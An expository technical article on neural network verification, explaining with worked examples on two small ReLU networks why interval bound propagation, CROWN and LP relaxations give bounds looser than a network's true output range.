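# Why computed bounds on neural network outputs are looser than the true output range

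## The true output range and the bounds compared with it

Neural network verification means proving statements about a trained network's output over a whole set of inputs, whereas testing only tries examples. A typical statement is that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph will alter the label an image classifier gives it. There are far too many altered photographs to try, so verification tools compute lower and upper bounds on the output that hold for every input in the set. Fast methods exist, but their bounds are usually wider than the network's true output range, sometimes so much wider that they are useless, and the extra width has several separate causes.

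Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a network with three layers is the function

f(x) = W₃ · φ₂(φ₁(x)) + b₃, where φᵢ(y) = max(0, Wᵢy + bᵢ).

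Each hidden layer φᵢ multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU to every entry. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. The value that enters a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation, and the neuron is active when that value is positive. On any part of the input space where the same neurons are active, only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so f is linear (plus a constant) there. The whole function is continuous and made up of these linear pieces.

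Here f outputs a single number. For a classifier, the useful choice is a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) expresses robustness using this margin. If the smallest margin over a neighbourhood of an input is positive for every rival class, every point in that neighbourhood gets the same label.

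The true range of f over a set X of inputs runs from the smallest value f takes on X to the largest. A bound is sound if no input in X can violate it, so a sound upper bound is never below the largest value and a sound lower bound is never above the smallest. Slack is the distance between a computed bound and the corresponding end of the true range. If the true range is 0.3 to 2 and a tool returns bounds of −0.2 and 2.1, the slack is 0.5 below and 0.1 above.

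Tools ensure soundness by only ever enlarging the set of possibilities. A relaxation may include combinations of neuron values that no real input produces, but it must include every combination that some input does produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this property for one standard construction in a theorem called *Sound convex relaxation*. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like the other leading ones, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

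A sound lower bound never exceeds the true minimum, so it can fail to certify a true statement but cannot certify a false one. Suppose the smallest margin is 0.3, so the label is safe. A lower bound of 0.1 is loose, but it is positive and therefore proves that the label is safe. A lower bound of −0.2 is also sound but does not prove this, because it would also be valid for a network whose smallest margin is −0.1, which does misclassify some input. The user cannot tell from the bound alone whether the network misclassifies an input or the bound is too loose. How much slack is tolerable depends on how far the true minimum is from the threshold of zero. Slack of 0.5 does not affect the proof when the smallest margin is 8, but prevents it when the smallest margin is 0.3.

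### Why tools do not simply compute the exact range

The true output range is easy to compute for a network with a handful of ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, finding the largest or smallest output is a linear program, meaning a linear function is optimised under linear constraints, which computers can do in polynomial time. Solving these programs for every on/off pattern and keeping the largest and smallest results gives the true range, but k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ patterns.

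In general this seems unavoidable. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, studied the reachability problem, which is to decide whether any input satisfying one list of linear constraints gives an output satisfying another. Katz and colleagues had claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but finding one is as hard as any problem of that kind. Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof. To show that solutions are quick to check, Katz and colleagues guessed a real-valued input without limiting how many digits it might need. To show hardness, they relied on a small sub-network that was supposed to force its input close to 0 or 1 but failed to do so.

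Both repairs are instructive. For the checking half, Sälzer and Lange guess the on/off pattern of the ReLUs in place of the input and then solve the linear program. A corollary is that reachability takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. For the hardness half they use the function

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½),

which is just the distance from x to ½. On the interval from 0 to 1 it equals ½ at the two ends and is smaller everywhere between. Now take a logical formula with n true/false variables and k clauses, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Sälzer and Lange turn the formula into a network with one hidden layer of 2n + k ReLUs. Its output adds up the distance terms, one per variable, and subtracts one penalty per clause; with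 inputs of 0 and 1 the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

That output never exceeds n/2 when the inputs are between 0 and 1, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Computing the network's maximum would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. The same construction shows that the maximum is no easier to find when the inputs may only be 0 or 1. In that case the distance terms are constant, and the output is n/2 minus the number of false clauses.

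Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also hard. They show that enumerating the flat pieces of an ℓ-layer network with d inputs and at most n neurons per layer takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor. They also show that this is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential. Enumeration is feasible with few inputs and few layers. With few inputs but many layers, the problem can still be hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, on convex input sets inside [0,1]⁴. The hardness depends on nonlinear activations. If every activation is the identity function, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the problem to a linear program.

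NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Even so, Salman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Newer exact methods reached medium-sized networks, but their running times depended heavily on how the network was trained. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) still lists poor scaling to large networks as a defect of every known algorithm. This is why researchers are interested in loose bounds that take less compute.

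### Masks and the box around them

In the photograph example the input set is a continuous region. Methods that explain predictions often work with a finite list of inputs instead. To find out which features of an input x mattered, they switch some of them off, which in practice means overwriting them with values from a baseline input z, such as all zeros or the average of the training data. A mask m records the choice: it is a vector with one entry per feature, 1 for a feature that keeps its value and 0 for one that takes the baseline value. The resulting input is

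m∗x + (1 − m)∗z,

with ∗ multiplying entry by entry. If x = (5, 2, 7), z = (0, 0, 0) and m = (1, 0, 1), the network receives (5, 0, 7). The network's output, as a function of the mask, is the value

v(m) = f(m∗x + (1 − m)∗z).

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this function to bound Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of the change in v when that feature joins each possible subset of the others. In the general form of the method, v is an average over many baselines; a single baseline is the simplest case. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks. One of the paper's image experiments divides the picture into 64 patches, which gives more than 10¹⁹ masks, too many to list.

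Bound propagation is designed to cover many inputs at once, but it starts from a box: each input has a lower and an upper limit, and every real number between them is treated as possible. It therefore cannot restrict an input to exactly 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange ran into the same obstacle in their hardness proof. No list of linear inequalities describes {0,1}ⁿ either, because any set defined by such a list that contains two points also contains every point between them. Boetius and colleagues therefore widen the set of masks from {0,1}ⁿ to the continuous box [0,1]ⁿ and run bound propagation on that.

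Every mask lies in the box [0,1]ⁿ, so a bound that is sound for the box is also sound for the masks. But the box also contains points that don't correspond to any subset of features. For example, an entry of 0.3 means a feature value that is 30% original and 70% baseline, and the network may output values on such blends that it doesn't output at any mask. So v has two true ranges, the discrete range over {0,1}ⁿ and the continuous range over [0,1]ⁿ. The continuous range contains the discrete one and can be strictly larger.

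Masking doesn't make the bounds any looser if the tool folds it into the first layer. The masked input, z + m∗(x − z), is linear in m apart from the constant z, so the tool can multiply column i of the first weight matrix by xᵢ − zᵢ and add W₁z to the bias. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with the same neurons, whose inputs are the mask entries. Anything true of bounds for ReLU networks on boxes therefore also holds for v.

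### Splitting the slack into gaps

Consider the upper side, and a tool that has returned an upper bound on v from one of the linear methods such as CROWN, which bound the output by linear functions of the input. Between that number and the largest value over the masks lie two other numbers:

discrete maximum ≤ continuous maximum ≤ LP bound ≤ fixed-slope linear bound.

The inequality on the left holds because the box contains every mask. For the middle inequality, suppose there are sound lower and upper limits on each neuron's pre-activation. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the ReLU is linear between them and needs no approximation. If the limits contain both negative and positive values, the neuron is unstable. The LP bound comes from replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains its graph between the two limits, and then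 maximising the output by linear programming. The linear program includes every computation the network can perform, along with many that the network cannot, so its maximum is at least as large as the network's true maximum.

The inequality on the right arises because linear methods simplify further, bounding each unstable ReLU by one line from above and one from below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. The region between them always contains the triangle, so the maximum can rise again. Salman and colleagues describe the two right-hand steps for lower bounds and inputs in a convex set: the relaxed minimum never exceeds the exact one, and fixing a single pair of lines per neuron gives a quick lower bound on the relaxed minimum.

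On the lower side the chain runs the other way:

fixed-slope linear bound ≤ LP bound ≤ continuous minimum ≤ discrete minimum.

Each step has a name.

| Gap | Upper side | Lower side |
|---|---|---|
| Mask relaxation gap | continuous maximum − discrete maximum | discrete minimum − continuous minimum |
| Convex relaxation gap | LP bound − continuous maximum | continuous minimum − LP bound |
| Slope gap | fixed-slope bound − LP bound | LP bound − fixed-slope bound |

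None of these gaps can be negative, and on each side they add up to the distance between the fixed-slope bound and the discrete range, because the numbers in the middle of the chain cancel. This sum is the total slack if only masks matter, but if the whole box matters, the mask relaxation gap is not an error and is left out of the sum. Boetius and colleagues define approximation error in the second sense, as the distance to the maximum or minimum over the box, and give two reasons their bounds can be loose, bound propagation and the continuous relaxation. The table divides bound propagation into two parts.

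The total does not depend on any convention, but each step's share of it depends slightly on the order of the steps. The chain widens the masks first and then relaxes the neurons. Relaxing the neurons first, while still allowing only whole masks, and then widening the masks would give the same total but might attribute part of it to a different step. The order used here is practical because the two left-hand numbers in the chain are true ranges of the unaltered network, which exact methods can compute for small cases.

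All the bounds must also use the same pre-activation limits, because wider limits make the triangle bigger. At a pre-activation of 0, the triangle's top edge has height 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, and height 1 with limits of −2 and 2. An LP bound computed with loose limits can therefore be worse than a fixed-slope bound computed with tight ones, which would make the "slope gap" between them negative. LeCates and Wu add that tighter limits also leave fewer neurons unstable, which removes some triangles altogether. The limits must also be sound over the whole box, not just over the masks. Otherwise the linear program might exclude a point of the box where v is large, and the LP bound could fall below the continuous maximum.

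Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes one interval per neuron forward through the layers, has no fixed place in this ordering. It is never tighter than the LP bound as long as the linear program's pre-activation limits are at least as tight as IBP's, because each triangle then fits inside the rectangle that IBP allows. But it can be tighter or looser than the fixed-slope bound. For a single ReLU whose pre-activation runs from −1 to 2, IBP gives the exact lower bound, 0, while a lower line of slope 1 gives −1. On networks where large terms cancel, the fixed-slope bound is often much tighter.

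### Two small networks

The running examples are two networks small enough to work through by hand. Both the networks and the arithmetic on them are original to this text. Each network has two mask entries, m₁ and m₂, with x = (1, 1) and z = (0, 0), so the masked input equals the mask. Below, s denotes m₁ + m₂.

- Network A computes ReLU(s − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − s).
- Network B computes ReLU(s − 0.5) − ReLU(s − 1.5).

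There are only four masks, and two of them give the same sum.

| Masks | s | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Network A computes the distance from s to 0.5. With m₂ held at 0, it is the function Sälzer and Lange used to single out 0 and 1. Its discrete range is [0.5, 1.5]. Over the box, s takes every value from 0 to 2, and the output is 0 where s is 0.5, for example at the half-mask (0.5, 0). The continuous range is therefore [0, 1.5], and the mask relaxation gap is 0.5 on the lower side and 0 on the upper side. Network A's output is at least 0.25 for every mask, but no sound method that treats the whole box at once can prove this, however precisely it handles the neurons, because the output falls below 0.25 at some points in the box.

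Network B outputs 0 until s reaches 0.5, rises with slope 1 until s reaches 1.5, and stays at 1 after that. The masks (0, 0) and (1, 1) already produce its smallest and largest values, so the discrete range and the continuous range are both [0, 1]. Its mask relaxation gap is therefore zero on both sides, and any slack in a bound on network B must come from how the bounding method treats the neurons.

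All four ReLUs are unstable over the box. The pre-activation s − 0.5, which occurs in both networks, ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The other two, 0.5 − s in network A and s − 1.5 in network B, both range from −1.5 to 0.5. Each pre-activation is a linear function of the mask, so interval arithmetic gives its exact limits, and every method can start from the same limits.

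## Interval bounds and the dependencies they lose

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any way to bound networks A and B. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) estimate in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

### The two rules

An affine layer turns its input vector x into Wx + b. Write the input intervals as a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r, where a radius is half an interval's width. IBP then computes the output intervals as

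centre = Wμ + b,  radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The sign of a weight does not affect the radius, because it only determines which end of the input interval gives the larger output. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the output interval runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Gowal and colleagues apply the same rule to any activation function that never decreases, such as tanh. The method has changed little since: *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the same product |W|r.

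Both rules are exact for a single neuron. If the inputs to a weighted sum can vary independently, the sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. That combination is a corner of the box, so the sum can reach the upper bound IBP computes. A ReLU never decreases, so its smallest and largest outputs occur at the two ends of its input interval.

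The condition that inputs vary independently holds in the first layer, where the inputs fill a box, but it usually fails in later layers, whose inputs are neurons that all depend on the same network input. Intervals don't record which of these neurons' values occur together, a limitation known as the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates it with x − x for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The upper limit of 1 comes from setting the first x to 1 and the second x to 0.

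*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) breaks a network into elementary operations, which shows where the dependency is lost. When a network copies a value x to two places, the pair (x, x) lies on a diagonal line, and IBP replaces that line with the square around it. Each copy still has the correct interval, so the bounds loosen only when a later layer adds or subtracts the copies. Other methods avoid this loss by keeping the equation y = Wx + b as a constraint. Among the relaxations considered in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), only IBP does not keep it.

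### Networks A and B under IBP

The pre-activation limits are already known: −0.5 and 1.5 for the neuron that both networks share, and −1.5 and 0.5 for the other one. The ReLUs turn these into [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], which are still exact. Only the output layer remains:

- Network A adds its two neurons: [0, 1.5] + [0, 0.5] = [0, 2].
- Network B subtracts the second from the first: [0, 1.5] − [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1.5].

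Network A's true maximum is 1.5. An output of 2 would require both ReLU(s − 0.5) = 1.5, which happens only at s = 2, and ReLU(0.5 − s) = 0.5, which happens only at s = 0. The lower limit of 0 is exact for the box.

On network B, whose true range is [0, 1], IBP gives [−0.5, 1.5], a slack of 0.5 on each side. An output of −0.5 would require s to be at most 0.5 for the first neuron and exactly 2 for the second. An output of 1.5 would require s to be exactly 2 for the first and at most 1.5 for the second.

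Slack of this size can easily determine whether a property can be proved. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, which predicts class 1 when the class 2 score minus the class 1 score is below zero. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, so the network always predicts class 1, but the IBP upper bound is 0.6, which is too loose to prove it.

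Some of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose a classifier's last layer computes two scores, 3h and 2h, from a neuron h between 0 and 1. Their intervals are [0, 3] and [0, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 3] for the margin. But the margin is 3h − 2h = h, so its true range is [0, 1]. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the subtraction with the last weight matrix before they compute any interval. This works because there is no ReLU between the last layer and the subtraction. Hidden layers have ReLUs between them, so their weight matrices can't simply be multiplied together.

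### How the slack grows with width and depth

The growth is easiest to see in a network without any ReLUs, which researchers call a deep linear network. Such a network is of little practical use, since its layers multiply out to a single matrix, but for the same reason its true range is easy to compute. Mao and colleagues show that for L layers and a vector ε of input radii,

true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,  IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε.

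The true radius and the IBP radius differ only in when the absolute values are taken. With two layers, each input reaches each output along one path per hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. In the true radius, these products are summed before the absolute value is taken, so paths with opposite signs cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each weight first, which prevents this cancellation.

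IBP is therefore exact on a two-layer linear network only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition but make a network much less capable. Few other weights satisfy it. If the product of the two layers is a d × d matrix, and none of its entries or the layers' weights is zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of its d² entries, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

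Mao and colleagues use propagation tightness to measure how far a network is from this condition. Propagation tightness is the width of the true output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means that the IBP interval is many times wider than the true interval. On the mask box, this ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75 for network A and 1/2 = 0.5 for network B.

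Before training, the weights are random, typically drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues divide the expected true width by the expected IBP width and get

τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large n this is close to 1.25/√n. The square root has a simple origin: a sum of n random terms of either sign typically has a size proportional to √n, while the sum of their absolute values is proportional to n. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is roughly 18 times too wide.

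Adding depth loosens the bounds more than adding width. If every hidden layer has at least n neurons, the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius for L layers is at most τ(n) raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For six layers of width 500, it is below 0.0002. Starting with smaller weights doesn't improve this ratio, because both radii shrink by the same factor.

ReLUs make the bounds slightly tighter. At a random starting point, about half the neurons are inactive and contribute no paths, so a wide two-layer ReLU network behaves like a linear one of half the width, and its tightness is higher by a factor of about √2. In simulations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues measured a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they also found that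 tightness before training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

### Tightness after training

Exact tightness is hard to compute for a ReLU network because it requires the true range. Mao and colleagues use a local version, which compares how fast the true interval and the IBP interval start to grow as a box expands from a single input. In a small enough box, no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear there and the matrix formulas apply once the inactive neurons are removed. For a small MNIST network, they also computed the exact value with mixed-integer programming. The local value differed from it by at most 0.5% for input changes up to 0.05 and by 2.2% for changes of 0.1.

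They then compared five ways of training a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. PGD (projected gradient descent) training searches for inputs the network gets wrong and trains on those, without using any bounds. IBP training minimises a worst-case error computed from IBP bounds. SABR does the same on a smaller box inside the full one. IBP-R uses IBP bounds only as a mild penalty, and COLT doesn't use them. An input change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by up to 2 of its 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label throughout the box. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

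| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2% | 69.3% | – | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 78.4% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 78.2% | 51.4% | 62.0% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6% | 48.2% | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% | 31.0% |

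The IBP interval is about a thousand times too wide on the PGD network for 2/255, but only about 2% too wide on the IBP network for 8/255. These figures support the 2018 argument by Gowal and colleagues that networks adapt during training until the crude IBP bound becomes tight. Mao and colleagues also prove for linear networks, under fairly strong assumptions, that reducing the extra error caused by the width of the IBP box doesn't lower tightness. In experiments with SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the box propagated during training, and much less on the size of the perturbation the network was meant to withstand.

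This adaptation lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since the weights must come close to the restrictive sign pattern described above. In the table, this accuracy falls as tightness rises. High tightness isn't necessary for robustness. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tightness of only 0.033 but the highest certified accuracy, because that accuracy was measured with a verifier much more precise than IBP.

Depth and width also have different effects after IBP training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255. Tightness fell rapidly up to 7 layers and then rose again, while the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then dropped. They interpret this as stronger regularisation, in which deep networks must give up more flexibility to keep the bounds usable. When they varied the width from half to 16 times the standard, tightness fell only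 gradually and the certified share kept rising, with diminishing gains.

Part of the reason may be that narrow layers enlarge boxes. If data vary in only k directions within a much larger input space, a linear layer can compress each data point to k numbers and a second layer can restore it exactly. Mao and colleagues show that for random directions, IBP still enlarges the box around a point by a factor of about 0.64k, whereas the smallest box that contains the true outputs grows roughly in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8.

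None of these tightness figures carries over to masks, because a mask box lets every feature move all the way from its original value to its baseline. A local measurement can overstate tightness over the whole mask box. In Network A, exactly one ReLU is active away from s = 0.5, so local tightness is 1, but the ratio over the whole box is 0.75. All of the slack comes from neurons that switch state inside the box. A local measurement can also understate tightness. In Network B, both ReLUs are active and the output is constant where s is above 1.5, so the true interval has zero width while the IBP interval grows. Local tightness there is 0, but the ratio over the whole box is 0.5.

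### What some network can achieve

The slack on network B is a property of how the network computes its function, and other weights can remove it. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(s − 0.5))

equals network B's output for every s. IBP now gives [0, 1.5] for the inner ReLU, then [−0.5, 1] for the input to the outer ReLU, [0, 1] after it, and finally [0, 1], the exact range. With one neuron per layer there are no dependencies to lose, and the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use steps of this form to prove that every monotone piecewise-linear function of one variable has a network on which IBP is exact for every input interval. Adding up rising steps loses nothing, because they all reach their upper limits at the same end of the interval.

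Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2019 that IBP can be nearly exact for networks that approximate continuous functions. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the set, the ends of the IBP interval are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a sub-network for each slice, with a final ReLU step that keeps its output between 0 and the slice's height. If f is well above a slice throughout the box, IBP correctly gives the slice's full height, and if f is well below it, IBP correctly gives 0. If a slice is well inside the range of f on the box, its sub-network outputs both 0 and the full height, so an interval containing both is correct. Error can come only from the few slices near the two ends of that range,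 and it is small because each slice is thin. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem from ReLU to a wide class of activation functions.

### What no network can achieve

The central theorem of Mirman and colleagues implies that, for some functions that take the same value at two different points, no ReLU network makes IBP exact on every box. Network A computes such a function, with output 0.5 at both s = 0 and s = 1 and less than 0.5 everywhere between. Whichever ReLU network computes this function, IBP includes 0.5 among the possible outputs on some interval strictly between 0 and 1. No input in that interval produces 0.5, so IBP isn't exact there. For network A itself, IBP gives [0, 0.5] on the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, where the true range is [0, 0.25].

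Rewriting a network can make IBP exact on one box without making it exact on every box. For example, rewriting network A as 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − A) makes IBP exact on the full mask box, where it now gives [0, 1.5]. But this requires knowing the true maximum, and on the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 IBP still gives [0, 0.5].

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) summarise the theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* as applying to non-invertible functions. That is slightly too broad, because network B's function is flat in places, and so not invertible, yet the rewritten network above is exact on every box. The problem arises when a function leaves a value and later returns to it. Every continuous non-monotone function of one variable does this, so a piecewise-linear function of one variable has an exact IBP network if and only if it is monotone.

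The theorem limits what IBP can prove about classifiers. Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the outer two should get a negative output and the middle one a positive output. Suppose a network classifies correctly all the way to the midpoints, −1 and 1. Its output is then positive between them and, by continuity, 0 at both. So there is a box strictly inside that region where the IBP bounds include 0 and IBP cannot prove the label, although it is correct. The limit is much stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must be correct within a distance α of each, with α at most 1. IBP cannot prove this for any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, which is nine points for α = 0.5.

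The positive and negative theorems are compatible because the positive theorem allows an error of δ and the negative theorem allows none. In the three-point example, let f(x) = 1 − |x| near the middle point. On the box from −0.9 to 0.9, the minimum of f is 0.1, so IBP can prove that the output of a network with δ = 0.05 is positive. On the box from −0.99 to 0.99, the minimum is 0.01, so the proof may fail for that network but will succeed for one with δ = 0.005. Each network has some δ, and the minimum of f is smaller than δ on boxes that extend close enough to the midpoints. The one-layer limit doesn't contradict the positive theorem either, because the positive theorem's construction uses several layers.

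Neither theorem determines the slack on a given trained network. The positive theorem guarantees that a different network with almost the same outputs has tight IBP bounds. Baader and colleagues give no training method for finding that network, however, and their construction uses a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that translating arbitrary networks into a form IBP can analyse is NP-hard. The negative theorem guarantees some slack on some box, but the slack could be tiny and the box could be one that nobody needs to verify. Tightness values of 0.001 and 0.977 are both consistent with the two theorems, so the slack on a particular network and box has to be measured.

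## Linear bounds and the choice of slopes

Linear bound propagation can keep some of the dependencies that IBP loses. It builds one linear function of the input that is never below the network's output and another that is never above it, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN's own slack comes from the slopes of the lines it draws around each ReLU and from the pre-activation bounds that determine where those lines can go.

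### Two lines around one ReLU

Take an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The upper line, which is the top edge of the triangle, joins (l, 0) to (u, u):

upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice:

lower line: αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

For a stable neuron, both lines are z if the neuron is always active, and 0 if it is always inactive.

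No single α is best for every z. A slope of 0 is exact for negative z but too low for positive z, and a slope of 1 is the other way round. CROWN's usual rule, the adaptive rule, sets α = 1 if u exceeds |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines, which is

½u(u − l) − ½α(u² − l²).

If u is larger than |l|, the second bracket is positive and the largest α gives the smallest area. If u is smaller than |l|, the smallest α gives the smallest area. When u = |l|, every slope gives the same area, and implementations choose differently. The rule in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* takes α = 1. Minimizing the area treats each neuron separately and does not guarantee tighter bounds on the network's output.

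### The backward pass

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN as two alternating steps, applied from the output back to the input. Let h be the vector of a layer's outputs and z the vector of its pre-activations. The upper bound starts from f = a·h + d, which is exact when h is the last hidden layer's output, a is the output weights and d is the output bias.

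1. Go back through the ReLUs by replacing each hᵢ with a line in zᵢ. If the coefficient aᵢ is positive, use the upper line. If aᵢ is negative, use the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
2. Go back through the weights by substituting z = Wh′ + b, where h′ is the output of the layer before. The coefficients become aW and the constant grows by a·b. This step is exact.

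Repeating the steps until h′ is the network's input gives f(x) ≤ a·x + d for every x in the box. The same steps give a lower bound if the two lines are swapped in step 1.

The last step is to turn the linear function into a number, which IBP's rule for a single weighted sum does exactly. For a box with centre μ and radii r, the upper bound is a·μ + |a|·r + d. On the mask box [0,1]ⁿ, the upper bound is d plus the sum of the positive coefficients, and the lower bound is d plus the sum of the negative ones.

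Step 1 introduces all the slack. In a network without ReLUs, the pass multiplies the weight matrices together and takes absolute values only at the end, so it gives the true radius, which IBP overestimates.

### Networks A and B under CROWN

Both networks contain the neuron ReLU(s − 0.5), with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Its upper line is 0.75s. Its lower line has slope 1 because u > |l|, so the line is s − 0.5. The other neuron has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 in both networks, so its lower line is 0. Its upper line is 0.5 − 0.25s in network A and 0.25s in network B.

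Network A adds its neurons, so both coefficients are positive:

A ≤ 0.75s + 0.5 − 0.25s = 0.5 + 0.5s ≤ 1.5,
A ≥ (s − 0.5) + 0 ≥ −0.5.

Network B subtracts the second neuron, so that neuron's lines swap:

B ≤ 0.75s − 0 ≤ 1.5,
B ≥ (s − 0.5) − 0.25s = 0.75s − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

The upper bound on A is exact, whereas IBP gave 2. But the lower bound of −0.5 is worse than IBP's 0, and clearly too loose, since a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. The line of slope 1 that bounds ReLU(s − 0.5) from below equals −0.5 at s = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. On B, CROWN returns [−0.5, 1.5], the same as IBP, so tracking s did not tighten the bounds.

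Other slopes do better. Let α₁ be the slope of the lower line for ReLU(s − 0.5) and α₂ the slope for the other neuron. The lower bound on A is then

α₁(s − 0.5) + α₂(0.5 − s) = (α₁ − α₂)(s − 0.5).

If the slopes are equal, this is 0 for every s, which is the exact minimum over the box. Any common value will do.

On B, the lower bound is α₁(s − 0.5) − 0.25s, which equals −0.5α₁ at s = 0 and 1.5α₁ − 0.5 at s = 2. Raising α₁ lowers the value at s = 0 and raises the value at s = 2, so the best choice is the one that makes them equal, α₁ = 0.25, where the bound is −0.125. The upper bound is 0.75s − α₂(s − 1.5), which equals 1.5α₂ at s = 0 and 1.5 − 0.5α₂ at s = 2. These are equal at α₂ = 0.75, where the bound is 1.125.

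Fast-Lin and DeepPoly are closely related to CROWN. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues show that it is a special case of their framework. DeepPoly comes from program analysis research, and LeCates and Wu treat it as equivalent to CROWN.

| Lower line of each unstable neuron | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (constant lines above and below) | [0, 2] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
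| Slope 0 | [0, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| CROWN's adaptive rule | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Fast-Lin (parallel lines) | [−0.25, 1.5] | [−0.375, 1.375] |
| Best slopes | [0, 1.5] | [−0.125, 1.125] |
| Continuous range | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |

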